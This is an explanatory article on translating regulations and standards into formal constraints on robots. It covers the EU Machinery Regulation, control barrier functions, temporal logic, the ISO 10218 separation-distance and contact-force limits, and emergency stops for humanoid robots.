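# Writing regulations and safety norms as mathematical constraints on robots

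## How a written rule becomes a constraint on a robot's motion

Robots that work near people are subject to product-safety law, technical standards, traffic codes, and customs such as which side of a corridor to walk on. The written rules were meant for people to read, but a robot's controller, the software that drives its motors, works only with numbers. Many times a second, it takes in measured positions, speeds and forces and outputs a command, so a rule affects the robot's motion only if someone has turned it into a condition on those numbers. Engineers call such a condition a specification, a formal statement of what the robot must or must not do that is precise enough for a machine to check.

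Writing specifications draws on law, logic and control theory. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, lists control barrier functions and temporal logic among the tools for verifying what a robot does. The rule "do not enter the marked zone while a person is inside" is enough to show how both work. Anyone judging the formal version of this rule, or of a much harder one, needs to find out how much of the written rule the formula captures, what the translator had to decide because the text left it open, and what the resulting guarantee depends on.

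### Kinds of rule and their legal force

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In most countries, a regulation is a more detailed rule that a ministry or agency issues under a statute. In the European Union, a regulation is legislation that applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive requires the states to write their own national laws. A technical standard sets measurable requirements that experts agree on in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. People enforce social norms only through disapproval. The word "norm" on its own means any rule that people expect others to follow, so it covers all of these.

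The central text for robots sold in Europe is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Article 8 of the Regulation allows a machine onto the market only if it meets the "essential health and safety requirements" in Annex III when properly installed and used in foreseeable ways.

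Two passages of that annex come close to the zone rule. Under the first, the operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zones, or else the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning, and people must have time to get out or to stop it from starting. The second covers machines that work with some autonomy and whose behaviour evolves by itself. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". Neither passage contains a distance, a speed or a reaction time. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its own risk assessment. If the state of the art puts some of the annex's objectives out of reach, the manufacturer must design the machine to approach them as far as possible. A court can apply that duty, but "as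 far as possible" gives a controller no value to compare a measurement with.

Standards supply most of the numbers that the law leaves out. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's agency for safety and health at work, explains that the law sets the mandatory requirements and European harmonised standards provide most of the technical detail. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation has written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, authorities presume under Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still contest this presumption of conformity.

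Following a standard remains voluntary. A manufacturer may choose another technical solution and show in its technical file that the solution meets the requirements. For one list of higher-risk machines, however, the European Union lets manufacturers assess their own product only if they have followed standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they must involve an outside body in the assessment. So a company that invents a better way of keeping robots out of occupied zones may face a more demanding assessment than one that uses the formula in the standard.

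Three months before the changeover, many of the standards needed for a presumption of conformity were not yet in place. According to IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, a safety-software vendor's status page last updated on 21 October 2026, more than 800 harmonised standards were listed under the old directive, but the first list under the new Regulation had yet to appear. The Commission expected to publish it before the end of the year and to carry over the vast majority of the old standards, some with restrictions. In October it showed an example, a standard for roller mills in the plastics and rubber industry, where the possible restrictions include the section on control systems, which contains the "movement space" clause. The Commission had also asked for new standards on self-evolving and autonomous mobile machines, but the standards bodies missed the first deadline, 20 January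 2026, for some of the work.

Until July 2026, a machine with an AI-based safety function, such as a vision system that detects people, risked falling under two sets of EU technical rules, those for machinery and those of the AI Act. That month, according to EUROGIP, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved the technical requirements for such systems into the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards made for the AI Act.

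### From sentence to controller

Suppose a factory puts up a sign reading "Do not enter the marked zone while a person is inside." For a robot to follow this rule, someone has to interpret the text, choose predicates, ground them in sensor data, write the formula, enforce it in the controller and check the result.

The word "enter" may mean crossing the line from outside, or it may mean being in the zone at all. If somebody walks in while the robot is already working in the zone, the robot breaks the rule only under the second reading. "Person inside" is also ambiguous, since it may or may not cover a hand reaching over the line or a technician who has come to repair the robot. Philosophers of law call this "open texture", meaning that nobody has settled in advance how ordinary words apply to every case.

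A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the state of the world. Two seem enough here, *person_inside* and *robot_inside*, but a rule written with only these two applies in the same way to a visitor who has wandered in and the technician with a permit.

Grounding links each predicate to something that the sensors measure. The marked zone becomes a polygon in the robot's map, which does not change when someone repaints the floor. *Robot_inside* needs a reference point on the robot. If the engineer chooses the centre of a cart whose bumper is 40 centimetres further forward, the bumper will enter the zone before the predicate becomes true. *Person_inside* might become "the laser scanner detects an object wider than ten centimetres within the polygon". This test counts a cardboard box as a person and misses someone crouching behind a pallet. The engineer must also choose a default for doubtful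 readings. Treating the zone as occupied unless the scanner shows it to be empty is cautious, but it will sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily.

A constraint in a robot's controller acts on the motor command itself, whatever produced that command. If the robot takes orders through a language model, it is easier to put the rule in the model's instructions, but this gives less assurance about the robot's motion. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned intelligence, points out that guardrails on text do not verify whether a generated action respects the limits of the robot's body and surroundings, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement.

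Checking can mean a mathematical proof, a simulation, or a comparison of the formula with recordings of what the robot did. The European Union will require some such recordings. Software-based safety systems in autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year in case an authority asks for proof of conformity. Before any of these checks, the translator can do a quick one by describing a dozen situations to the person who put up the sign, asking which of them break the rule, and seeing whether the formula sorts them the same way.

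### Safe sets and safety filters

Control engineers describe a robot by its state, a list of numbers that, together with the commands to come, determines how it will move. For a cart on a straight track the simplest state is one number, its position x in metres. Let the zone begin at x = 5, let x refer to the front bumper, and let a person be inside. The rule then allows every position up to the line. Define

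h(x) = 5 − x

and the allowed positions are those with h(x) ≥ 0. This is the safe set. The function h is the distance left before the line, and it turns negative once the cart has crossed.

What the rule demands over time is forward invariance: a cart that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Checking h at each instant and braking at zero would come too late, so the usual method limits how fast h may fall. Yang, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAGE*, a paper on walking robots in hallways, give the condition in its standard form. For a robot whose state changes as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, h is a control barrier function (CBF) if at every state some command satisfies

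∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −γ(h(x)).

The left side is the rate of change of h under the command u. The function γ on the right is increasing and is zero at zero. The simplest choice is to multiply h by a positive constant, also written γ. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all at the boundary. With a constant γ, it implies that h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−γt). This bound shrinks but never reaches zero, so a cart that starts outside the zone stays outside.

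For the cart, assume that the command u is its speed and that it takes up that speed at once. Then h falls at the rate u, and with γ = 0.5 per second the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.5·(5 − x).

The cart may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is four metres from the line and half a metre per second when it is one metre away, and it must stop at the line. If it is already 40 centimetres inside the zone, the limit is minus 0.2 metres per second, so it must back out at 0.2 metres per second or faster.

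A safety filter applies this limit while leaving the rest of the robot's software alone. The ordinary controller proposes a command u_nom, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to the CBF condition.

The solution is the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Suppose the proposed command from the cart's ordinary controller is always 1.2 metres per second. While the cart is more than 2.4 metres from the line, the limit is above 1.2 and the filter changes nothing. After that, the filter sends a speed in metres per second equal to 0.5 times the remaining distance in metres. The cart is 88 centimetres from the line two seconds after reaching the 2.4-metre point and 12 centimetres away after six seconds, and it keeps getting closer without crossing. When the person leaves, the constraint no longer applies and the cart drives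 on.

The rule on the sign doesn't specify γ. With γ = 2, the cart would hold its full speed until 60 centimetres from the line and then slow down hard. Both settings satisfy the rule, but they would feel different to the person in the zone. An engineer chooses the value, usually to get smooth motion, and that choice determines how close and how fast a robot may approach somebody.

### Rules about order and time

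A barrier function enforces one kind of requirement, that the robot's state remain in a set. Written rules can also require that something happen eventually, within a time limit, or only after something else. Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Its formulas are true or false of a run, which is a record of which predicates hold at each moment. It has three main operators. "Always φ" holds if φ is true at every moment from now on. "Eventually φ" holds if φ is true now or at some later moment. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ becomes true at some moment and φ is true at every moment before it.

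The two readings of "enter" give different formulas. The strict one is *always (person_inside → not robot_inside)*, where the arrow means "if … then". The lenient one is *always (person_inside → not robot_enters)*, where *robot_enters* is a new predicate that is true only at the moment when the robot crosses the line inwards.

In the first of three runs, "waits", a person is in the zone from the start and leaves after five seconds, and the robot enters at second seven. In "surprised", the robot is working in the zone when a person walks in at second three and stays, and the robot drives out at second five. In "blocked", the person stays in the zone and the robot never enters.

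| Formula | Waits | Surprised | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (person_inside → not robot_inside) | true | false | true |
| always (person_inside → not robot_enters) | true | true | true |
| eventually robot_inside | true | true | false |
| (not robot_inside) until (not person_inside) | true | true | false |

In the bottom row, the "until" formula gives misleading results in two cases. In "surprised", the zone is empty at the start, so the formula is satisfied at once and doesn't constrain anything that happens afterwards. In "blocked", the robot does nothing wrong, but the formula is false because the person never leaves. To express "wait outside for as long as it takes", a translator has to use logicians' weaker "until", which doesn't require the second event to occur.

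Operators can also include time limits. *Always (person_enters → eventually within 2 seconds not robot_inside)* gives a robot two seconds to leave after someone enters, and the "surprised" run only just meets this limit. This formula may be closer to what the factory intended than any in the table, although the two-second limit isn't on the sign.

"Always h(x) ≥ 0" means that the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant, so a safety filter can enforce this kind of rule. The filter does not help with "eventually" rules. A cart with a dead battery satisfies the strict zone rule but does no work, so the planning software above the filter has to make sure the work gets done.

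### What the guarantee rests on

A real cart could still cross the line even though the proof is correct, because the proof assumes that the cart reaches any commanded speed instantly. A heavily loaded cart that can brake at no more than 0.2 metres per second squared needs 3.6 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second. The filter steps in 2.4 metres from the line, so the cart stops 1.2 metres inside the zone. Adding the speed v to the state and subtracting the braking distance gives h = 5 − x − v²/(2·0.2), which makes the filter act earlier. This version still assumes that the brakes can deliver 0.2 metres per second squared on a wet floor.

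Every such proof applies to a model of the robot. Yang and colleagues use a reduced model, which describes a legged robot by a few numbers, such as position and heading, instead of by its many joints. Their equation linking the reduced motion to the full machine uses an "approximately equal" sign. Their general definition of a CBF also places no bound on the command, although motors have limits.

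The condition above assumes that the command changes continuously, but a digital controller holds each command for an interval. If the cart's controller updated only every three seconds, then at two metres from the line it would command a speed of 1 metre per second, hold it for three seconds, and leave the cart one metre past the line. Yang and colleagues therefore also use a discrete version, in which h at the next step must be at least ρ times its current value, with ρ between 0 and 1. For an update every tenth of a second, ρ = 0.95 gives the cart the same speed limit as before.

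The filter computes h from the measured position, so if the measurement places the cart 15 centimetres further back than it is, the cart will settle 15 centimetres past the line while the computed h stays above zero. If the scanner misses a person, the filter applies no constraint for that person. Feng and colleagues propose measuring a robot's controllability partly by how often it satisfies its CBF constraints. That measure is useful, but if h comes from the robot's own estimates, the rate can be 100 percent even if the robot hits someone. Computers and brakes can also fail outright, and a separate discipline, functional safety, deals with how often a protective function may fail dangerously.

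Forward invariance guarantees that a robot stays in the safe set only if it starts there. If a person steps into a zone where the robot is already working, the safe set suddenly changes and the robot is outside it, so the guarantee does not apply. The CBF condition will then drive the robot back towards the line at some speed, perhaps past the person's feet. Stopping immediately might be safer, but neither the sign nor the mathematics determines which the robot should do.

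No proof can show that h was the right function. Yang and colleagues note that engineers often define the safe set by hand, or else learn it from data or build it from a map of obstacles. Strawn and Sokol (2023), a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue in their draft *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* that regulators should use barrier functions and statistical guarantees to certify robots. They observe that risk regulation works best on problems that people can quantify, and in their own example they define safety as a low chance of physical collision. They also warn that if developers alone choose the definition, it may fail to protect everyone. Preventing collisions is a fair reading of the purpose of a painted line on a factory floor, but a worker who uses a wheelchair and needs more than two seconds to get clear might have asked for a different number.

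## ISO 10218: keeping distance from workers and limiting contact force

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, includes a formula for how far a moving robot must stay from a worker and a table of how hard it may touch one. A committee has therefore done much of the translation in advance, whereas an engineer had to invent every number for the factory sign. The engineer still has to fill in values, and most of the remaining judgement goes into choosing them.

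Part 1 of the standard is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that combine an arm with a tool, a task and a workplace. The 2011 edition of Part 2 listed four ways for a person and a robot to share a space but gave little detail on any of them. The robot can stand still while the person is there, or the person can guide it by hand. Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the robot slows as a person comes closer and stops before the two can touch. Under power and force limiting (PFL), the robot may touch the person as long as the contact is gentle enough.

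### What the 2025 edition took over

ISO (2016) first published the details separately, in ISO/TS 15066. This is a technical specification, a format ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. In its introduction, ISO wrote that the values for power and force limiting were "expected to evolve in future editions".

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of that document. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the texts clause by clause and traced where each piece went. The separation formula is now in Annex L, which is normative, so an integrator who claims to follow the standard has to satisfy it. The contact limits for 29 regions of the body are in Annex M, and the method for measuring contact is in Annex N. Both annexes are informative, meaning they give guidance. The committee kept the values in Annex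 M as they were in 2016.

The contact limits in Annex M are more binding than the label "informative" suggests. The main text refers integrators to the annex when they set up a force-limited application, and a new clause requires them to measure forces and pressures. Hartmann and colleagues expect this requirement to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, since integrators will need special measuring equipment.

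ISO (2025) also dropped the term "collaborative robot" from Part 2, on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. This makes sense for anyone writing a formula, because the constraints depend on what the robot is doing. The same arm needs different contact limits when it carries a foam block than when it carries a blade, and a heavy workpiece can lengthen its stopping distance. Part 2 applies only to workplaces where the operators are working adults. It excludes healthcare, household use and places open to the public, so it does not support using its numbers in a hospital corridor, for example. It also does not cover the hazards of mounting an arm on a mobile platform.

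### From walking speed to a speed limit

Suppose the tool on a robot arm is moving straight towards a worker at speed v when a sensor measures the distance between them. The robot must be able to stop before they meet, even if the worker keeps walking towards it.

For a reaction time T, the robot carries on as before, because the sensor, the safety controller and the brakes all need time. It covers a distance vT. Then it brakes with constant deceleration a, which takes v/a seconds and a further distance of v²/(2a). The worker walks at speed w throughout and covers w(T + v/a). With a margin C added for uncertainty, the protective separation distance is

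S = w(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression as the minimum radius of the field that a laser scanner monitors around a robot. The margin C covers the scanner's measurement tolerance and how far part of a body can enter the field before the scanner detects it. The paper sets w to 1.6 metres per second, a walking speed from ISO 13855, a separate standard on where to place light curtains and similar devices.

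A controller usually has the opposite problem: it has measured the distance d and needs the highest permitted speed. Setting S equal to d and solving the quadratic equation for v gives

v_max = √(w² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − w.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with this speed limit, which it treats as the conventional one. It uses a margin of 0.25 metres, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a human speed of 1.6 metres per second. The third column of the table below shows the resulting limits. The other two columns change only the human speed, to zero for someone standing still and to 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. The second value is a constant fixed by ISO 13855, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial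 Humanoid Robots* (2026).

| Distance | Person still | Person at 1.6 m/s | Hand at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 2.61 m/s | 1.41 m/s | 1.22 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.60 m/s | 0.56 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 0.49 m | 0.78 m/s | 0 | 0 |

At one metre, the robot may move at 0.56 metres per second and needs only 15 centimetres to react and stop. The margin takes up another 25 centimetres, and the remaining 60 allow for the person walking towards the robot, which they may not be doing. At 49 centimetres the robot has to stand still, because the margin and the distance a person could walk during the reaction time add up to the whole gap.

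Even a formula this explicit can be translated incorrectly. Parma and colleagues state the speed limit for a negative human speed, but elsewhere in their paper a positive value means that the person is approaching, and their parameter table lists plus 1.6. Someone who took the condition literally and entered minus 1.6 would get a limit of 3.76 metres per second at a distance of one metre.

Many combinations of robot speed and safety distance satisfy the formula. In many cells the scanner monitors a field of fixed size. A large field lets the robot move fast, but people who are only walking past keep entering it and stopping the robot. A small field causes fewer stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. Bajrami and colleagues filmed two working cells over several shifts, counted how often each possible field would have stopped the robot, and proposed the one that lost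 the least production time. In one cell they shortened the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9 percent on average across the two cells. The camera did not control the robot, and a safety engineer reviewed each proposal, so a camera error could reduce output but not disable the scanner.

Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German integrators in which 75 percent said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and respondents named ISO/TS 15066 most often. Yet the team could not recruit any company beyond its two partners. Even those were reluctant to change a safety concept that had passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment, so the first set of values tends to stay in use.

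### Predicting the closest approach

The conventional speed limit is calculated as if everyone near the robot were walking straight at it, so a worker standing still at a bench half a metre away nearly stops the robot for as long as they work there. Parma and colleagues want the controller to use the person's actual motion, including whether they are speeding up or slowing down.

Their barrier function is

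h = d_min − C,

where d_min is the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began an emergency stop now. To calculate it, the controller assumes that the robot continues at its present speed for the reaction time and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It also assumes that the person keeps the acceleration just measured until the robot has stopped. The smallest distance can occur at the start, at the end, or at a moment in between when the two are moving at the same velocity along the line that joins them. The controller works out which case applies from the direction of the robot's motion and from whether the gap is growing or shrinking at the start, after the reaction time and at the end.

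For example, suppose a person one metre away is approaching at 0.8 metres per second and slowing down by 1 metre per second squared, while the robot moves towards them at 0.6 metres per second. The robot would take 0.39 seconds to stop, during which it would cover 16 centimetres and the person 24. The predicted minimum distance is therefore 60 centimetres and h is 0.35 metres, so the robot may carry on. Under the conventional formula, it would need a distance of 1.04 metres at the same speed and would have to slow down.

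The controller applies the usual CBF condition to this h for every relevant pair of points on the robot and the person, with γ set to 9.65 per second. It repeats the calculation 500 times a second.

The team built two controllers that use this constraint. Method I is a safety filter like the cart's, but it corrects the arm's acceleration and may move the arm off its planned path to avoid a person. Method II can also slow the arm's progress along the path, and it limits how far each joint may stray from it. The baseline follows the conventional speed limit and can only slow the arm along its path.

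In the main comparison, all three ran for 15,000 simulated seconds on the same pick-and-place task with the same recordings of human movement. The "mean speed factor" in the table is the average speed along the path divided by the planned speed.

| | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Path points reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Mean speed factor | 0.15 | not applicable | 0.81 |

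A lap took about six minutes with the baseline, 15 seconds with Method I and 19 seconds with Method II. Method I was fast partly because it missed more than a third of the points it was supposed to visit, and its evasive movements took the arm into the operator's workspace. Its average distance from the planned path was 3.8 centimetres, compared with 1.4 for Method II. On a real ceiling-mounted UR10e industrial arm, the averages were 2.3 centimetres for Method I and 1.1 for Method II.

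The difference between 41 and 789 laps does not isolate the benefit of barrier functions, because the baseline assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 metres per second, while both new methods used the recorded motion. Most of the gain may well come from dropping that worst-case assumption. A baseline that used the measured human speed in the old formula would have separated the two effects. The three measures also do not count how often the distance fell below the margin.

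### Does the predictive controller comply?

Parma and colleagues claim more than the evidence supports when they conclude that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety" and describe it as complying with the standard's guidelines on separation.

A person is standing still half a metre from the robot, which is approaching at 0.6 metres per second. The predicted minimum distance is 34 centimetres, so h is positive and the robot may continue. The conventional formula would limit it to about 1 centimetre per second. If the person moved towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the two would meet after a quarter of a second, with the robot still travelling at about 0.4 metres per second. Updating the prediction 500 times a second doesn't help, because the robot in this calculation already reacts at the first sign of movement. The example exaggerates the danger, since nobody reaches walking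 speed instantly, but only the conventional rule covers this case.

The margin C is meant to cover such errors. In the scanner formula it covers sensor tolerance and undetected reaching, and Parma and colleagues also use it to absorb changes in the person's acceleration during the stop. It can absorb less at higher speeds because the stop takes longer. A stop from 0.6 metres per second takes 0.39 seconds, so a margin of 25 centimetres covers an error of up to 3.3 metres per second squared in the estimated acceleration. From 1 metre per second the stop takes 0.55 seconds, and the tolerable error falls to about 1.7 metres per second squared. Both figures assume that sensor errors use up none of the margin.

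In the real tests, the margin was sometimes too small. A plot from one run, with a camera tracking a live person, shows intervals in which h was negative. The arm was already retreating in some of them, but in others it was still moving towards the person, because the person's movement had reduced h faster than the motors could reverse the arm. A negative h means that the predicted gap was below 25 centimetres, not necessarily that there was a collision. However, the robot had left the safe set, which forward invariance should have ruled out. The paper suggests a larger C as a remedy, which would slow the robot, but does not report by how much.

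The controller has two fallbacks for when it cannot calculate a proper command. If no command satisfies all the constraints, it drops every constraint except the motors' physical limits and brakes as hard as it can, and progress along the path stops until the arm is back near its planned position. If a solution exists but the computer does not find it within the 2 milliseconds allowed, the controller repeats its previous command. That happened in 0.0004 percent of cycles, or about once every eight minutes. Repeating a command once hardly matters, but repeating it several times in a row might if the command was to accelerate towards someone.

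An optimisation program chose the controller's parameters by rewarding speed and penalising both path errors and safety violations. Enough speed can therefore outweigh the penalty for a violation, although the standard sets a limit. One of the published parameters also looks wrong. The joint limit meant to keep Method II near its path is 4.43 radians (about 254 degrees) for the first two joints and wider for the others. Unless that is a misprint, the limit can hardly have constrained the arm, and Method II worked by slowing the arm down.

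A normative annex of the standard's 2025 edition sets minimum reliability levels for safety functions, including separation monitoring. Parma and colleagues note that sensors with certified tracking of people have started to reach the market. For their own tests, they used a commercial stereo camera to find 18 points on the body, a second sensor to check the position, and a Python program on a desktop computer. They report no safety rating for this chain, so an integrator could not install it as the protective function based on this paper alone.

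### Covering every possible movement

A robot can use live measurements of a person without relying on a forecast of their movement. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) use reachable sets for this in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. A reachable set contains every state a system could reach within a given time. If a person's hand moves no faster than 1.6 metres per second, then after a tenth of a second it must be within 16 centimetres of its measured position, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay.

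In every control cycle, the program plans one short step of the robot's intended movement followed by a complete stop. It calculates the space that the robot would sweep out and the space that each part of the person's body could reach in the same period. If the two never overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the stop from the last plan that passed the check. Since the robot starts from standstill and each step it takes comes with a checked stop, it can always stop safely. This is the same induction used to prove forward invariance, but without a function h.

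Keeping a safe distance depends entirely on the assumed bound on the worker's speed, which may be too low for hands. The framework applies 1.6 metres per second to every part of the body, citing ISO 13855, although that standard uses 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. Correcting this would only mean changing a constant and accepting a slower robot.

To measure how much the method slows the robot, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in front of a stationary Schunk arm. They then simulated how far the robot would have moved along its path under different rules, as a percentage of the distance it would have covered without reacting to people. With a fixed zone, in which the robot stops whenever anyone is within 1.17 metres of its base, it covered 6.8 percent. Reachable sets with a ban on contact raised this to 59.2 percent.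 So a large part of the loss under a fixed zone is avoidable, even if the controller still allows for anyone moving at 1.6 metres per second in any direction. The result can't be compared directly with the laps of Parma and colleagues, because the tasks, robots and baselines differ.

Thumm and colleagues had to let the robot touch people to get much beyond 59 percent. Their full system, SARA shield, permits contact below an energy limit and completed 92.6 percent. In a live trial, where people could see and react to the moving robot, the robot completed 93.7 percent with contact allowed and 55.9 percent without it.

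### How hard a robot may touch someone

Power and force limiting requires a model of what happens in a collision. Let a robot arm with effective mass m_r meet a body part with effective mass m_b at relative speed v. At the moment of greatest compression, both are moving at the same speed. The energy that has gone into squeezing the tissue by then is

E = ½μv², where μ = m_r·m_b / (m_r + m_b).

If the tissue behaves like a spring with stiffness K, the same energy equals F²/(2K), where F is the peak force. A limit on force or on energy therefore gives a limit on speed:

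v_max = F_max / √(μK) = √(2E_max / μ).

The reduced mass μ is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A free hand that weighs little moves out of the way before it absorbs much energy. If the hand is lying on a table, it can't move, so the table in effect gives it an enormous mass and μ becomes the mass of the robot. In the standard, transient contact is a blow from which the body part can recoil, and quasi-static contact is clamping.

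Thumm and colleagues give the values needed to calculate the speed limit for contact with a hand. The standard's energy limit for contact with a blunt object is 0.49 joules, and the effective mass of a hand is 0.6 kilograms. In one of their experiments, the Schunk arm had an effective mass of 4.261 kilograms at the point of contact. The reduced mass μ is then 0.53 kilograms for a free hand, which gives a speed limit of 1.37 metres per second. If the hand is clamped, μ rises to 4.261 kilograms and the limit drops to 0.48 metres per second.

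The shape of the tool changes the answer again. The same paper lists energy limits for sharper shapes pressed against a clamped hand, which come from laboratory tests and not from the standard. With the same arm, they give these speeds:

| Contact with a clamped hand | Energy limit | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s |
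| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

The speed limit for a single robot arm and a single body part can range from 0.10 to 1.37 metres per second. SARA shield is designed to select the right limit as the robot moves. It treats clamping as impossible if, for instance, the gap between the robot and the nearest table or wall is wider than the body part, or if every point of the robot link is moving away from that surface. Otherwise it applies the clamping limit. For free contact it is stricter than the two-body model, because it compares the limit with the robot's whole effective energy and makes no allowance for recoil. Without the classification, the program assumed clamping at all times, and the robot completed 82.3 percent of its path instead of 92.6 percent.

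The test for a gap between robot and worker depends on the worker's body size. The program uses the 95th percentile of human body dimensions and assumes that someone will tell the system when an unusually large person works next to the robot. The guarantee therefore depends partly on a supervisor doing so.

The framework also has to assume that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact, because a person can exceed the limit even when the robot is still. In the two-body model, a hand that hits the stationary Schunk arm at 1.6 metres per second puts 0.67 joules into the collision, which is above the limit. Separation monitoring also misses this case, since it counts a stopped robot as safe.

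To test the result, Thumm and colleagues pressed the arm against a certified force-measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They used four tool shapes and five body parts with five measurements each, and none exceeded its limit. They told the program where the body part was, so the tests do not cover errors in tracking people. For free contact, they let the robot hit a pendulum and calculated from the height of its swing how much energy it had received. A pendulum cannot gain more energy than the robot had, so the robot's energy was at least as high as the pendulum's, whereas Thumm and colleagues argue that it was no higher. The experiment is good evidence about harm because little energy reached the pendulum, but it does not confirm how much energy the robot had.

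### Where the limits come from

The standard's contact limits are based mostly on pain. Hartmann and colleagues describe the original table in ISO/TS 15066 as a list of pain thresholds for 29 body regions. Researchers usually find such thresholds by pressing a blunt object against a part of a volunteer's body that cannot move away and asking when the pressure begins to hurt. According to Thumm and colleagues, such studies seem to confirm the standard's values, though the results vary widely.

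The agreement does not extend to sharp objects. In tests on tissue outside the body, the standard's limits were too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged tool clamped a body part. In a later study of free contact, critical skin injuries occurred only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher than under clamping. The standard may therefore be too lax when a sharp gripper traps a hand, while a limit based on clamping is stricter than necessary for a glancing touch in open space. The newer values also have a weakness, because Thumm and colleagues use them on the assumption that human skin behaves like the skin of an animal's dewclaws.

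The standard's simple method sets the robot's effective mass at half its total mass, but work that Thumm and colleagues cite found this incorrect and recommended the reflected mass, which is how heavy the arm feels at the contact point in its current pose. The choice matters mainly when the worker's hand is clamped. Using 15 kilograms instead of 4.261 lowers the speed limit from 0.48 to 0.26 metres per second for a clamped hand, but only from 1.37 to 1.30 for a free hand.

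A shortcut in the standard treats any contact as safe if the robot moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots can exceed the force limits at that speed and that sharp tools can injure. By their own figures, even the light Schunk arm has 0.13 joules of energy at that speed. That is more than the standard's limit of 0.11 joules for a trapped face, and over six times the limit for an edge against a clamped hand.

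Better measurements could settle some of these disputes, but not whether the limit should be set at the first sensation of pain, at a bruise or at a cut. The table of limits in the SARA paper mixes these criteria. For a hand that is free to move, it allows 0.49 joules from a blunt surface and 2.0 joules from a wedge. The blunt value comes from the standard's table, which is based on pain, and the wedge value comes from a study of skin injuries. A robot that followed the SARA table could therefore hit a worker's hand with about four times as much energy if its tool were wedge-shaped rather than blunt.

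ISO's committee decided how much discomfort a worker should accept so that an industrial robot can run faster. ISO lists manufacturers, integrators, safety bodies, employers and employees among the groups that had the opportunity to take part in drafting. A pain threshold is a defensible choice because it is cautious and researchers can measure it on volunteers, which they could not do for serious injuries. But the limit applies to each contact separately. The speed formula has no term for how often contact occurs, so the permitted speed is the same whether the robot touches a worker's hand once a month or four hundred times a shift.

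## Emergency stops on robots that can fall over

The distance rules in ISO 10218 depend on the robot being able to stop. Cutting the power reliably stops an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If it loses power while walking, it falls, possibly onto the person the emergency stop was meant to protect.

### Three ways to stop a machine

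EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric describes Category 0 as "immediate removal of power to the machine actuators", which are the motors and other parts that produce movement. Category 1 is a controlled stop in which the machine keeps its power while it brakes and loses it after it has stopped. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards, according to JVL's motor manual *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*. The machine's builder chooses a category based on a risk assessment.

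*Stop Categories*, a web article on machine safety, reports that the standards do not permit Category 2 stops, which leave the power on, as emergency stops. With the power on, a software fault could set the machine moving again, whereas a machine without power stays still even if its computer has crashed. Some fixed machines need extra hardware to stay still without power. For example, a vertical axis may drop, so builders add a mechanical brake to hold it.

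If a humanoid's brakes lock every joint in the middle of a step, it will probably topple. Its safe state is to stand and balance, which requires working sensors, software and motors the whole time. But safety standards for machines are written for fail-passive machines, which become safe when their power goes off. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a study that four Siemens engineers published in August 2026, calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

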